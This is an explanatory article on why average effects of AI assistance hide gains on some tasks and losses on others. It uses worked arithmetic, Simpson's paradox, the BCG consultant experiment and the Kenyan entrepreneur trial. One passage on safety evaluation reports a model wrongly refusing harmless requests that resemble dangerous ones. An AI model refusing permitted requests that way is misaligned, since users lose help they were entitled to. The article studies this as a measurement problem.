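# How AI's effects differ by type of task, and how averages hide it

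## What an average effect measures and what it can hide

AI assistance is help that a person gets from an AI system while doing a task, such as when a lawyer drafts with a chatbot, a programmer accepts code from a coding tool, or a doctor reads a scan alongside a program's analysis. Researchers measure the effect of this help by comparing results with and without it. They usually report the *average effect*, which is the mean difference in some outcome over all the tasks and people in the study. But the same assistance can improve results on one kind of task and worsen them on another, sometimes within a single job. The average may then be correct for the study as a whole without accurately describing the effect on any kind of task in it.

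This also matters outside office work, because trials of people working with AI increasingly inform decisions about AI itself, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a report for the research institute RAND. They call such trials human uplift studies. *Uplift* is how much access to AI raises people's success at a task, compared with the resources they would have had without it. In safety research, the task is often one that governments want to keep difficult.

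### The experiment behind the number

In the simplest design, researchers randomly split participants into two equal groups, give one group an AI system, and assign both groups the same tasks. They choose the outcome to measure beforehand, such as the share of tasks done correctly, the minutes per task, or the number of security flaws in the finished program. The average effect is the mean outcome in the AI group minus the mean outcome in the other group.

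Trials assign access to AI at random because people who choose to use it tend to be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials. Simply comparing users with non-users would credit the AI with the effects of that skill or motivation. But people who are given access don't always use it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial of AI note-taking tools in which physicians used the tools in only about a third of their visits. The average difference between the groups therefore includes all the visits where physicians had a tool but didn't use it. That is the right figure for a hospital deciding whether to buy licences, but it doesn't measure the tool's effect when a doctor uses it.

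The average effect also depends on what the comparison group can use. Suppose people with AI succeed on 77% of their tasks. The effect is 12 points if the comparison group works unaided and succeeds on 65%, but only 3 points if it has a search engine and succeeds on 74%. Misuse research usually compares AI with the ordinary internet, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. This choice makes sense because a would-be attacker without a chatbot can still search the web. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) split 153 novices between the internet alone and the internet plus large language models, then counted how many could complete laboratory work that models the building of a virus. Keeping AI out of the internet group is getting harder because search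 engines now include it, and *STREAM* warns that people in that group may get AI help without looking for it.

Researchers can also compare a person working with AI to the AI working alone. If the pair beats the unaided person, the result is *augmentation*. If it beats both the person alone and the AI alone, the result is *synergy*, which is much harder to achieve. Sometimes the relevant comparison is with taking no action. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, individual AI models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Even the highest of these rates was below that of a hypothetical policy of doing nothing, which carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

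### The same effects under different task mixes

Suppose a company's analysts do two types of task, A and B. A *task type* (statisticians call it a stratum) is a group of tasks that researchers define in advance by a shared feature. AI raises the analysts' success rate by 20 percentage points on type A, from 60% to 80%, and lowers it by 20 points on type B, from 85% to 65%.

The average effect can't be determined until somebody states the *task mix*, meaning the share of each type of task in the work.

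| Task mix (A/B) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 65% | 77% | +12 points |
| 50/50 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0 |
| 20/80 | 80% | 68% | −12 points |

The AI, the analysts and the tasks are the same in every row. Changing only the proportions of the tasks moves the average effect from a solid gain to zero to a solid loss.

The arithmetic behind the table is short. Overall success with AI is the success rate on A times the share of A, plus the success rate on B times the share of B. Overall success without AI has the same form with the unaided rates. If both groups face the same mix, subtracting one line from the other leaves

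average effect = (share of A × effect on A) + (share of B × effect on B),

and with more types the sum simply gets longer: Δ = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ, where the shares w add up to one. For the 80/20 mix this gives 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12. The average effect is a weighted sum of the effects on the separate types, and the weights come from the study's choice of tasks, not from anything the AI does.

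The middle row is a case of *cancellation*. A trial with an even mix would show an average effect of zero, but so would a trial of an AI that made no difference to either type, so nobody could tell the two apart from the overall figure. Recruiting more people would only narrow the margin of error around the zero. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to plan an analysis of separate groups alongside the average because the average can be near zero while some groups gain a great deal and others lose a great deal.

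An average is less misleading when AI helps with every type of task. If AI added 30 points on A and 10 on B, the average would fall between 10 and 30 whatever the mix, because a weighted average cannot leave the range of the numbers that go into it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a similar pattern between groups of people instead of types of task. In its randomized experiment, an AI assistant improved the work of both more and less educated participants, but the less educated gained 0.408 standard deviations more (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). A single average would misstate the size of the benefit for each group, but it would not hide harm to either group.

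The analysts' case is worse because AI helps on one type of task and harms on another, which is called a *sign reversal*. In a 1985 paper in *Biometrics*, the medical statisticians Gail and Simon called the same problem with drugs a qualitative or crossover interaction, as distinct from a non-crossover interaction, in which effects differ only in size. They developed a statistical test for crossover interactions because they judged that these usually matter more for treatment. A doctor who knows only the average effect will still choose the right drug if effects differ only in size, but will choose the wrong drug for some patients if they differ in sign.

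In medicine, a treatment that helps patients on average rarely harms a particular subgroup. Yusuf, Wittes and colleagues argue in *Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients* that subgroups are far more likely to differ in the size of an effect than in its direction. They advise readers to generally disbelieve apparent reversals, because such findings have mostly failed to replicate. That record is a reason for caution when searching for reversals in the subgroups of an AI trial, but it probably doesn't apply fully. A drug trial gives one substance to patients with one disease, whereas an AI system answers some questions well and others badly, so harm on particular tasks needs no unusual explanation. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI substantially improved performance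 on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

Gans also uses a toy example to show how an evaluator can use the wrong weights without noticing. A bridge is made of two repeating spans, one of 2 metres and one of 8 metres. Short spans are safe and long ones sag. An engineer who averages over spans gets (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 metres. But a walker spends 20% of the crossing on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres would accept the bridge on the engineer's figure and reject it on the walker's. The spans stand for gaps between the things an AI system knows. A benchmark that counts each region of knowledge once will make the system look better than it is for a user, whose questions land more often in the wide gaps. This result depends on questions falling evenly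 across the whole territory. A user whose work clusters where the system is strong would find it better than the benchmark suggests. In both cases the benchmark weights tasks differently from actual use, and an analyst who has results for each type of task can reweight them to match the real mix, a procedure called post-stratification.

### Errors that differ in cost

So far every failure has counted the same. Suppose instead that, in the 80/20 mix where AI raised success by 12 points, an error on type B costs the company ten times as much as an error on type A.

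An error on A counts here as one unit of harm and an error on B as ten. Without AI, analysts fail on 40% of A tasks and 15% of B tasks, so the expected harm per task is 0.8 × 0.40 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.15 × 10 = 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62. With AI, they fail on 20% of A tasks and 35% of B tasks, so it is 0.8 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 10 = 0.16 + 0.70 = 0.86. Expected harm rises by more than a third even though the success rate also rises. In every hundred tasks, AI prevents 16 errors on A, which removes 16 units of harm, and causes 4 errors on B, which adds 40.

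This is *severity weighting*, and it changes how much type B work the company can have before AI does more harm than good. If only success rates count, AI is worth having as long as type B makes up less than half the work. If an error on B is ten times as harmful as an error on A, type B must make up less than one task in eleven. With an 80/20 mix, AI reduces total harm if an error on B is less than four times as harmful as an error on A, and increases it beyond that.

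Somebody has to choose the severity weights, and "ten times as bad" is rarely a measured quantity. One response is to try several sets of weights and see which results change. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) does this for systems that answer questions about medical images and decline to answer when unsure. It sorted question types into three tiers of harm and measured how much of the workload a system could take on while keeping its error rate under a ceiling, first with equal weights and then with weights of 1, 3 and 9. The ranking of the competing methods hardly changed. On one dataset, with the ceiling at 20%, the usable share of the workload roughly halved under the steeper weights, while on another it rose slightly. Nobody could have known the direction of these changes without calculating them. Severity weights can therefore overturn a judgement about how much work to hand over even when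 they barely affect the ranking of methods.

A favourable total can also conceal serious errors if it counts the user's saved effort as a benefit. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) describes a theoretical triage case with three high-stakes categories and one routine one. Without AI, a person with limited attention spends it all on telling the high-stakes categories apart. AI advice can make the routine category seem worth checking too, which leaves less attention for the high-stakes ones. In the worked example, the person's decisions get worse, but the person is still better off overall once the effort of paying attention is counted. The example is constructed, so it shows only that this can happen. The paper recommends auditing accuracy for each category, along with any change in how carefully people follow up.

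### Simpson's paradox

Everything above assumes that the AI group and the comparison group had the same mix of tasks. That is true in a randomized trial, apart from chance, but often not in records of ordinary work, where differences in task mix can distort the overall comparison in another way.

A second hypothetical company never ran a trial, but it has logs of 200 tasks, half of them done with AI. Its staff tend to use the AI when a task looks hard.

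| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) | 64 of 80 succeed (80%) |
| Hard tasks | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) | 8 of 20 succeed (40%) |
| All tasks | 58 of 100 succeed (58%) | 72 of 100 succeed (72%) |

The success rate with AI is 10 points higher on both easy and hard tasks, but 14 points lower overall. Each overall rate is an average weighted by the mix of tasks, and 80% of the tasks done with AI were hard, compared with 20% of those done without it. If staff had done the AI group's mix of tasks without AI, they would have succeeded on 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48%. The 14-point deficit combines a 10-point gain from AI (58 against 48) with a 24-point drop from the harder mix of tasks (48 against 72). A manager who looked only at the overall rates could withdraw a tool that helps on both types of task.

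This is Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the share of cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. The article distinguishes the paradox from an effect that varies, as at the first company, where the relationship reverses in only some subgroups. In Simpson's paradox, the overall relationship disagrees with every subgroup, which requires a link between the grouping and the treatment, such as the habit of saving the AI for hard tasks. Assigning tasks at random, or giving both groups the same proportions of each type of task, removes that link and prevents the paradox.

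People sometimes confuse Simpson's paradox with dilution or cancellation. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled analysis showed no such spillover, but analysing the ambiguous contexts separately revealed significant deterioration for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper invokes Simpson's paradox, but dilution or cancellation better describes damage in one kind of context that disappears in the pooled result. Keeping the test's mix of contexts the same before and after training would prevent Simpson's paradox, but cancellation can occur even in a perfectly balanced experiment, and the only solution is to report each type of context separately.

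Leaderboards that rank AI systems can fall into the true paradox when the systems were not all tested on the same items. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) studies how simple averages break down as more results are missing and test items vary more in difficulty. It contrasts a language benchmark in which every system has a score on every item with evaluations of cybersecurity products, where only 67% of the results exist and some types of attack are far harder to stop than others. A product that was not tested on the hard attacks gets an inflated average. The paper proposes using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each item's difficulty and each system's ability. Its evidence for the general pattern comes from controlled simulations.

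Adjusting for task type is not always right. Suppose the staff of the second company take on harder tasks *because* they have AI, tasks they would otherwise have turned away. Then AI caused the change in the mix of tasks. The 10-point gain is still the effect on a given type of task, but the tool also caused the company's overall success rate to drop from 72% to 58%, and an analyst who adjusts for task type will miss that drop. The logs would look the same whether or not AI caused the change in mix. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, statistics alone cannot settle which is true; one has to know how people came to do the tasks they did. Even a randomized trial can have this problem if participants pick their own tasks after learning which group they are in.

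The overall effect is a weighted sum of the separate effects when they are measured as differences in success rates. Medical papers often report odds ratios instead (the odds of success with treatment divided by the odds without), and an overall odds ratio can fall outside the range of the separate ones even in a balanced trial. Differences in percentage points are therefore safer for comparing an overall effect with the separate ones.

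### Which results are safety findings

Some of the numbers in such studies bear on safety, and others only on output. The safety numbers include error rates, misuse uplift and, in programming, the rate of *vulnerabilities* (flaws that an attacker could exploit). For AI systems that answer the public directly, they also include how often a system gives harmful answers and how often it refuses.

The word "help" in this list doesn't always describe a good outcome. The calculation is the same whether AI makes analysts more successful or makes novices more successful at a step towards making a pathogen. *Principles and Guidelines* avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word presupposes that performance improves, when AI access may also leave it unchanged or lower it. In cases of misuse, if an attacker must complete several steps in a row, the overall success rate is not an average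 of the success rates for each step.

An overall score for refusals can hide two opposite kinds of failure. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that a model can err by complying with a dangerous request or by refusing a harmless one that resembles it, and that a benchmark which records only "refused" or "answered" cannot show whether the model was safe, overcautious or confused. On a test with 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones, a retrained model might correctly refuse ten more of the dangerous requests and wrongly refuse ten more of the harmless ones, leaving its overall score unchanged. Whether the new model is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a useless one, and on what share of real requests are dangerous, which is surely far from half.

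### When the average is the right number

Average effects still have value, though philosophers of science have disagreed about them. Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober dismissed the average effect as a "sorry excuse for a causal concept", while John Dupré defended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is closer to Dupré's view, because an average effect carries real causal information. If giving people AI raises success on average, it must raise success on at least some types of task, though it may lower success on others.

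An average effect is the right number for a decision when it gives each type of task the weight that the decision should. If the first company's work is 80% type A, if errors on A and B matter equally, and if it must either give everyone the AI for everything or give it to no one, then +12 points is the figure it needs, and it has reason to accept the loss on type B. Lobentanzer goes too far in arguing that headline averages will systematically misrepresent the benefit to any specific user, team or organisation, since a study's average is useful to an organisation whose work matches the study's. Such a match is uncommon, though. Lobentanzer's review compares a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, on large projects they knew well, with another in which programmers finished a single self-contained task 56% faster. The people differed as well as the tasks, so the contrast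 doesn't isolate the effect of task type. Still, a software firm would need to know which trial its own work resembles before budgeting on either figure.

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a useful template for stating a result, which includes the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its margin of error, the comparison and the period of study. In that form, the company's result would be that among its analysts, on work that is 80% type A, access to AI raised success by 12 points compared with no AI. Without the task mix, the sentence would become a claim about AI in general, which the data cannot support.

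If the company can choose which tasks to use AI for, it needs to know the effect on each type of task rather than the average. Using AI only on type A gives a success rate of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 85 = 81% at the 80/20 mix, compared with 77% when AI is used on everything. If errors on B are still ten times as harmful, expected harm per task is 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.46, compared with 0.62 with no AI and 0.86 with AI on everything.

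## Office work: gains on some tasks and more errors on others

The companies in those examples are hypothetical, but in 2023 researchers found a sign reversal in real office work, in the experiment with management consultants that Gans cites. The consultants worked at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and some had access to GPT-4, then the strongest model available. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term *jagged frontier* for the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly. The boundary is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of it, and the consultant may be unable to tell which is which.

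### The experiment with consultants

The experiment involved 758 early-career consultants. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two sets of tasks, then randomly divided the people in each set into three groups. One group worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Everyone first did a similar task unaided so the researchers could adjust for differences in ability. The participants had reason to try hard, because BCG commended the top fifth to their supervisors and withheld from the bottom 5% a credit that counted towards their bonus.

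In one set, 385 people did 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe and bringing it to market. The tasks included proposing shoe ideas for a neglected sport, dividing the footwear market into segments, and drafting a press release. The researchers had tested these tasks beforehand and confirmed that GPT-4 could produce good work from simple prompts, which is what "inside the frontier" means in this study.

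The other 373 people did a single case, based on the kind BCG uses in job interviews. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow, using notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of figures. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes held details that changed the answer. The researchers used several rounds of pretests to develop a task that consultants would do very well but GPT-4 would struggle with unless it got a lot of guidance. When someone simply pasted in the instructions, figures and interviews, GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion.

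| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks (inside the frontier)** | | | |
| Quality, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case (outside the frontier)** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
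| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

Averaged over the two AI groups, people with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks and reached the last one 25.1% sooner. Three business-school students graded each answer and gave scores 30% higher to people with GPT-4 alone and 34% higher to people who also had the overview. Specialists in shoe design later regraded the answers without knowing who had used AI, and found slightly larger gains.

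On the brand case, AI lowered the share of correct recommendations by 19 percentage points across the two AI groups combined. (The abstract says "19% less likely", but a 19-point fall from 84.5% is a relative drop of about 23%.) The error rate rose from under 16% to 29% with GPT-4 and 40% with GPT-4 and the overview. The researchers attribute the extra errors to consultants accepting AI output where their own judgement would have been better. The AI groups also finished about 7 and 11 minutes sooner, so a firm that timed its consultants without checking their answers would have recorded a gain on both sets of tasks.

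Graders who didn't know the correct answer also scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, and gave the two AI groups scores 18% and 25% higher than the group without AI. The advantage held even among people who recommended the wrong brand. This comparison is less reliable, because only 20 people without AI got the case wrong, compared with 85 people with it, and the two groups probably differ in ability. Someone who gets the case wrong without AI may be a weaker consultant than someone who gets it wrong by following GPT-4, and stronger consultants may write better memos anyway. The overall increase in coherence doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing randomly formed groups, and it should worry any manager who judges a recommendation by how well it is argued.

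The effect of the overview is harder to interpret. People who received it did slightly better than people with GPT-4 alone on the shoe tasks, but about 11 points worse on the brand case. If the overview made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one on the brand case in 8 to 10 of every 100 such experiments (p = 0.08 to 0.10), depending on which participant characteristics the analysis adjusts for. Researchers usually require fewer than 5. The overview group also spent less time on the case than the group with GPT-4 alone, and that difference is statistically clearer. Perhaps the overview made people more willing to leave the case to GPT-4. Training in prompting could plausibly backfire, but this needs testing in a second experiment before anyone plans around it.

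### What one case can establish

The harm on the brand case is unlikely to be due to chance, since the fall in correct answers remains significant after the researchers correct for testing several outcomes. But the result may not apply to other office work, because they tested only one such case and built it to defeat GPT-4. The 19-point loss therefore doesn't estimate AI's effect on difficult consulting problems in general, and AI might have helped on another case that people find equally hard. The researchers also chose to test eighteen tasks inside the frontier and one outside it, a ratio that doesn't reflect how consultants divide their time.

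The two sets of tasks are also hard to compare because the researchers measured success differently. Graders rated the shoe tasks on a scale, whereas the brand case had a correct answer. On the brand case, AI raised the ratings but lowered correctness, so if the researchers had used only ratings, they would have reported that AI helped on both sets. Nobody knows whether the shoe plans would have sold any shoes. Part of the difference between the two sets could therefore come from measuring how good the work looked in one and whether it was right in the other. Dell'Acqua and colleagues defend the two measures as the way consultancies judge such work, but acknowledge that ratings may be biased. The regrading by design specialists helps, because people who know footwear should be harder to impress with fluent prose, but it still doesn't test correctness.

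The use of different people for the two sets matters less. They were assigned at random and the groups had similar backgrounds, so there is no reason to think that the people who did the brand case were weaker consultants. But because no one did both sets, the study did not observe the same consultant gaining on one task and losing on the other.

The same model improved some work and damaged other work done by similar people at the same firm. This one well-measured example is still enough to show that AI's effects can differ in sign. It also gives reason to doubt that skilled and motivated professionals will catch an AI system's mistakes in their own field. But one example can't show how common the tasks where AI does harm are, or where to expect them.

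### Where the boundary lies now

Any 2023 account of which tasks fall inside the boundary is out of date, because models have since improved a great deal on work that resembles the brand case. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions about business-school cases, many of which require combining a narrative with figures. GPT-4 Turbo, a close successor to the consultants' model, earned 63.9% of the available marks. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released about two years later, earned 87.2%. The share of answers that met every criterion in the marking scheme rose from 13.2% to 47.6%. This stricter measure is more relevant to a problem like the brand case, where an answer can be thorough and still miss the detail that decides it.

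Performance is still uneven, in ways that a manager could not easily predict. Three leading models averaged 80.1% on marketing and sales and 95.0% on relations between business and government. Yet a question's subject and type (such as whether it involves numbers or calls for a subjective judgement) together explain only about 5% of the variation in scores. Nearly half of the variation occurs between questions about the same case. A rule such as "use AI for strategy but not for marketing" would therefore miss most of the variation.

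Progress also extends well beyond business cases. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 work tasks that consist at least partly of text. An output counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones. This suggests that AI is improving across a broad range of tasks, but its success still varies by type of work. Across all 41 models in the survey, the success rate ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

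Results depend heavily on how much of a job the test covers. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations and found that they improved roughly linearly over time. By September 2025, the best model's work was at least as good as a human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Complete freelance projects are harder. The Remote Labor Index, described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, covers projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best agent's success rate on the index rose from 2.5% at launch to 16.1% with Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. On a test of professional spreadsheet work that accompanies Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the leading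 model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 38.3%. Surge AI sells data to AI developers, so it has some interest in tests that models fail, but the trap in the consultants' task was also in the spreadsheets.

All these figures describe models working alone, so they can't establish whether giving a person a model helps. That also depends on how well the person would have done unaided and whether they notice the model's mistakes. A model that is right 70% of the time could help a novice who is right 40% of the time and harm consultants who are right 84.5% of the time. As models improve, this risk should apply to fewer tasks, but people may also trust a better model more on the tasks where it still fails.

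*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* provides some evidence about people using a newer model. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina had to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem from several sources of information. An assistant running on GPT-4.1 raised scores by at least 0.83 standard deviations in both education groups. The task's format resembles that of the brand case. But the participants weren't consultants, and the researchers didn't look for a problem the model would get wrong, so the result doesn't show whether consultants using a current model would still accept its wrong answer to such a problem.

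### Advice for entrepreneurs in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A random half got access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp, and the other half got a standard business guide. Owners could ask the adviser about anything, and it answered each question with three to five suggestions. The researchers then surveyed all the owners about their revenue and profit over about two months and combined the answers into one index.

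On average, the adviser had no statistically significant effect. An early version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. That interval rules out the gains of around half a standard deviation found in earlier studies of writing and customer support, but not a modest benefit.

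The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses were performing above the median before the experiment with those whose businesses were below it. In the lower half, access to the adviser reduced performance by nearly 10%. In the upper half, it may have raised performance by over 15%. The loss is better established than the gain. In the online appendix to the published article, Otis and colleagues correct for multiple tests and report p-values of 0.02 for the loss, 0.09 for the gain and 0.02 for the difference between the two halves. Retellings tend to leave out this uncertainty. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers themselves write that AI "boosted revenues and profits by 15%" among the stronger businesses.

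The researchers have given two explanations for the split. In 2024 they attributed it to the owners' questions. The two halves asked similar numbers of questions, but the weaker businesses seemed to ask about harder problems. One owner wrote that low demand was bankrupting a shoe shop, while another, with money to spend, wanted to know how to expand to a new location. Advice can do little for a firm that lacks capital or customers, and following it may cost money. To measure difficulty, they used software to score how closely each question resembled one from a business in dire trouble. The difference in scores between the two halves was only weakly significant, with a p-value of 0.10 when each owner counted once.

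The researchers dropped that explanation in the published article. They now conclude that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different suggestions. Weaker owners tended to pick generic ones, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which cost them money without bringing in enough new business. Stronger owners more often made changes that suited their circumstances. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

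This second account fits the published analysis better, but it isn't an experimental result. The researchers randomized access to the adviser, but the owners decided which suggestions to follow. A struggling business may cut its prices because it can't afford to try anything else, so poor judgement may be only part of the explanation.

### Differences between people and differences between tasks

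The two explanations are easy to confuse because different people usually ask about different problems. Suppose AI advice raises profits by 20% when the question is about expansion and lowers them by 15% when it is about a crisis, no matter who asks. If 80% of the stronger owners ask about expansion and 80% of the weaker ones ask about a crisis, the average effect is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 15 = +13% for the stronger owners and 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 15 = −8% for the weaker ones. These averages are close to the results in Kenya, even though the owners' judgement plays no part in this example.

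The same two averages could arise if everyone asked about the same things and the weaker owners chose badly among the answers. Weaker owners would then need help with choosing, whatever they ask about. If the averages differ because of what owners ask about, the adviser should stop offering suggestions about crises to anyone.

To tell these apart, researchers have to compare both kinds of people on the same type of task, preferably one they assign. Researchers assigned the tasks in the BCG experiment, so the reversal can't have come from better consultants choosing the shoe-design task. Outside an experiment, AI might also change the mix of tasks people do, though it doesn't always. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which AI saved knowledge workers time without detectably changing their mix of tasks.

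Other studies of office work have mostly reported differences between people, often in the opposite direction from those found in Kenya. The best known followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% or more, while the most experienced gained little. Gans notes that the gains also varied with the type of problem. If a company sends its routine calls to novices, their larger gains may be partly due to the type of call rather than their inexperience.

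The consultants show a similar pattern on the shoe tasks. In HBS AI Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), AI users who scored in the lower half on the first task, which they did without AI, improved by 31% on the second, compared with 11% for the upper half. These figures don't subtract the change among people who had no AI on either task. People who do badly on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, even without help, so part of the gap is probably regression to the mean.

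Greater skill isn't always an advantage, either. In a study of law exams that Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite, the weakest students gained a great deal from AI, while stronger students did worse with it. So AI doesn't consistently favor weak or strong workers. In their article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the Kenya researchers suggest that the kind of task decides who benefits. A weak worker can use an AI-written email almost as it stands. But when a business owner asks for help running the business, the output is a list of possible actions, and its value depends on the owner's ability to choose among them.

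## Why the same assistance helps on one task and harms on another

In Kenya, the AI adviser's effect seems to have depended on which suggestions the owners followed. The same mechanism is easier to work out for tasks with one right answer, such as deciding whether a mole is cancerous. The person forms an opinion, the AI recommends an answer, and the person either switches to it or doesn't. If the two already agree, the advice usually changes nothing, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own opinion.

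When they disagree and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out under slightly different names:

| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | Mistake corrected | Under-reliance |
| AI wrong, person right | Over-reliance | Mistake avoided |

*Over-reliance* means accepting AI output when one's own judgement would have been better, and *under-reliance* means rejecting AI output when it would have been better. Some researchers define the terms more broadly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure these behaviours, counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. But someone who would have made the same mistake alone loses nothing by following the AI, so a study using the broad definition can overstate the harm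 AI causes.

The overall rate at which people accept advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. All the decisions are right if the person rejects only the wrong recommendations, but only a third are right if the person rejects only correct ones.

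### The accuracy of a person with AI

Four quantities determine how accurate the pair will be:

- p, how often the person would be right alone
- q, how often the AI is right
- a, how often the person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong
- b, how often the person accepts the AI's answer when it is wrong and they are right

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combine them as follows (the letters here are simpler than theirs):

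accuracy of the pair = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − b) + (1 − p)qa

The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the person is right and rejects the advice, and where only the AI is right and the person accepts the advice. Subtracting p, the person's accuracy alone, leaves the effect of the AI:

effect = (1 − p)qa − p(1 − q)b

This is the rate of mistakes corrected minus the rate of mistakes caused.

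Suppose an analyst is right 80% of the time alone. When the AI disagrees with her, she accepts its answer 60% of the time if it is right and 30% if it is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, its advice corrects her mistakes in 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 10.8% of cases and causes new ones in 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 2.4%, so her accuracy rises by 8.4 points. If the AI is right half the time, its advice corrects mistakes in 6% of cases and causes them in 12%, so her accuracy falls by 6 points.

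| AI alone | Analyst alone | Analyst with AI | Compared with analyst alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 88.4% | +8.4 | −1.6 |
| 80% | 80% | 84.8% | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| 70% | 80% | 81.2% | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| 50% | 80% | 74.0% | −6.0 | −6.0 |

The analyst's skill and her trust in the AI are the same in every row, so the fall in the AI's accuracy alone turns a gain into a loss. If the AI were right 90% of the time on half her tasks and 50% on the other half, the average effect would be only +1.2 points.

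In this example, the AI improves the analyst's accuracy if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. It can help her even when it is less accurate than she is, because she is twice as likely to accept its advice when it is right as when it is wrong. If she accepted right and wrong advice at the same rate r, the formula would reduce to p + r(q − p). Her accuracy with AI would then always lie between her own and the AI's, so she could gain from a more accurate AI but never achieve synergy.

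The formula assumes that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. In practice, some cases are hard for both, so they have fewer disagreements in which one could correct the other. For someone who is better than chance at spotting good advice, shared mistakes make the gain smaller than the formula predicts.

The consultants' brand case is close to the extreme where the AI is always wrong. The effect is then −pb, so the fall in correct answers from 84.5% to 70.6% means that about 16% of the consultants who would have been right without AI switched to a wrong answer. In the group that also received the prompting overview, 29% did. These are minimum estimates, because GPT-4 may have led some consultants to the right answer.

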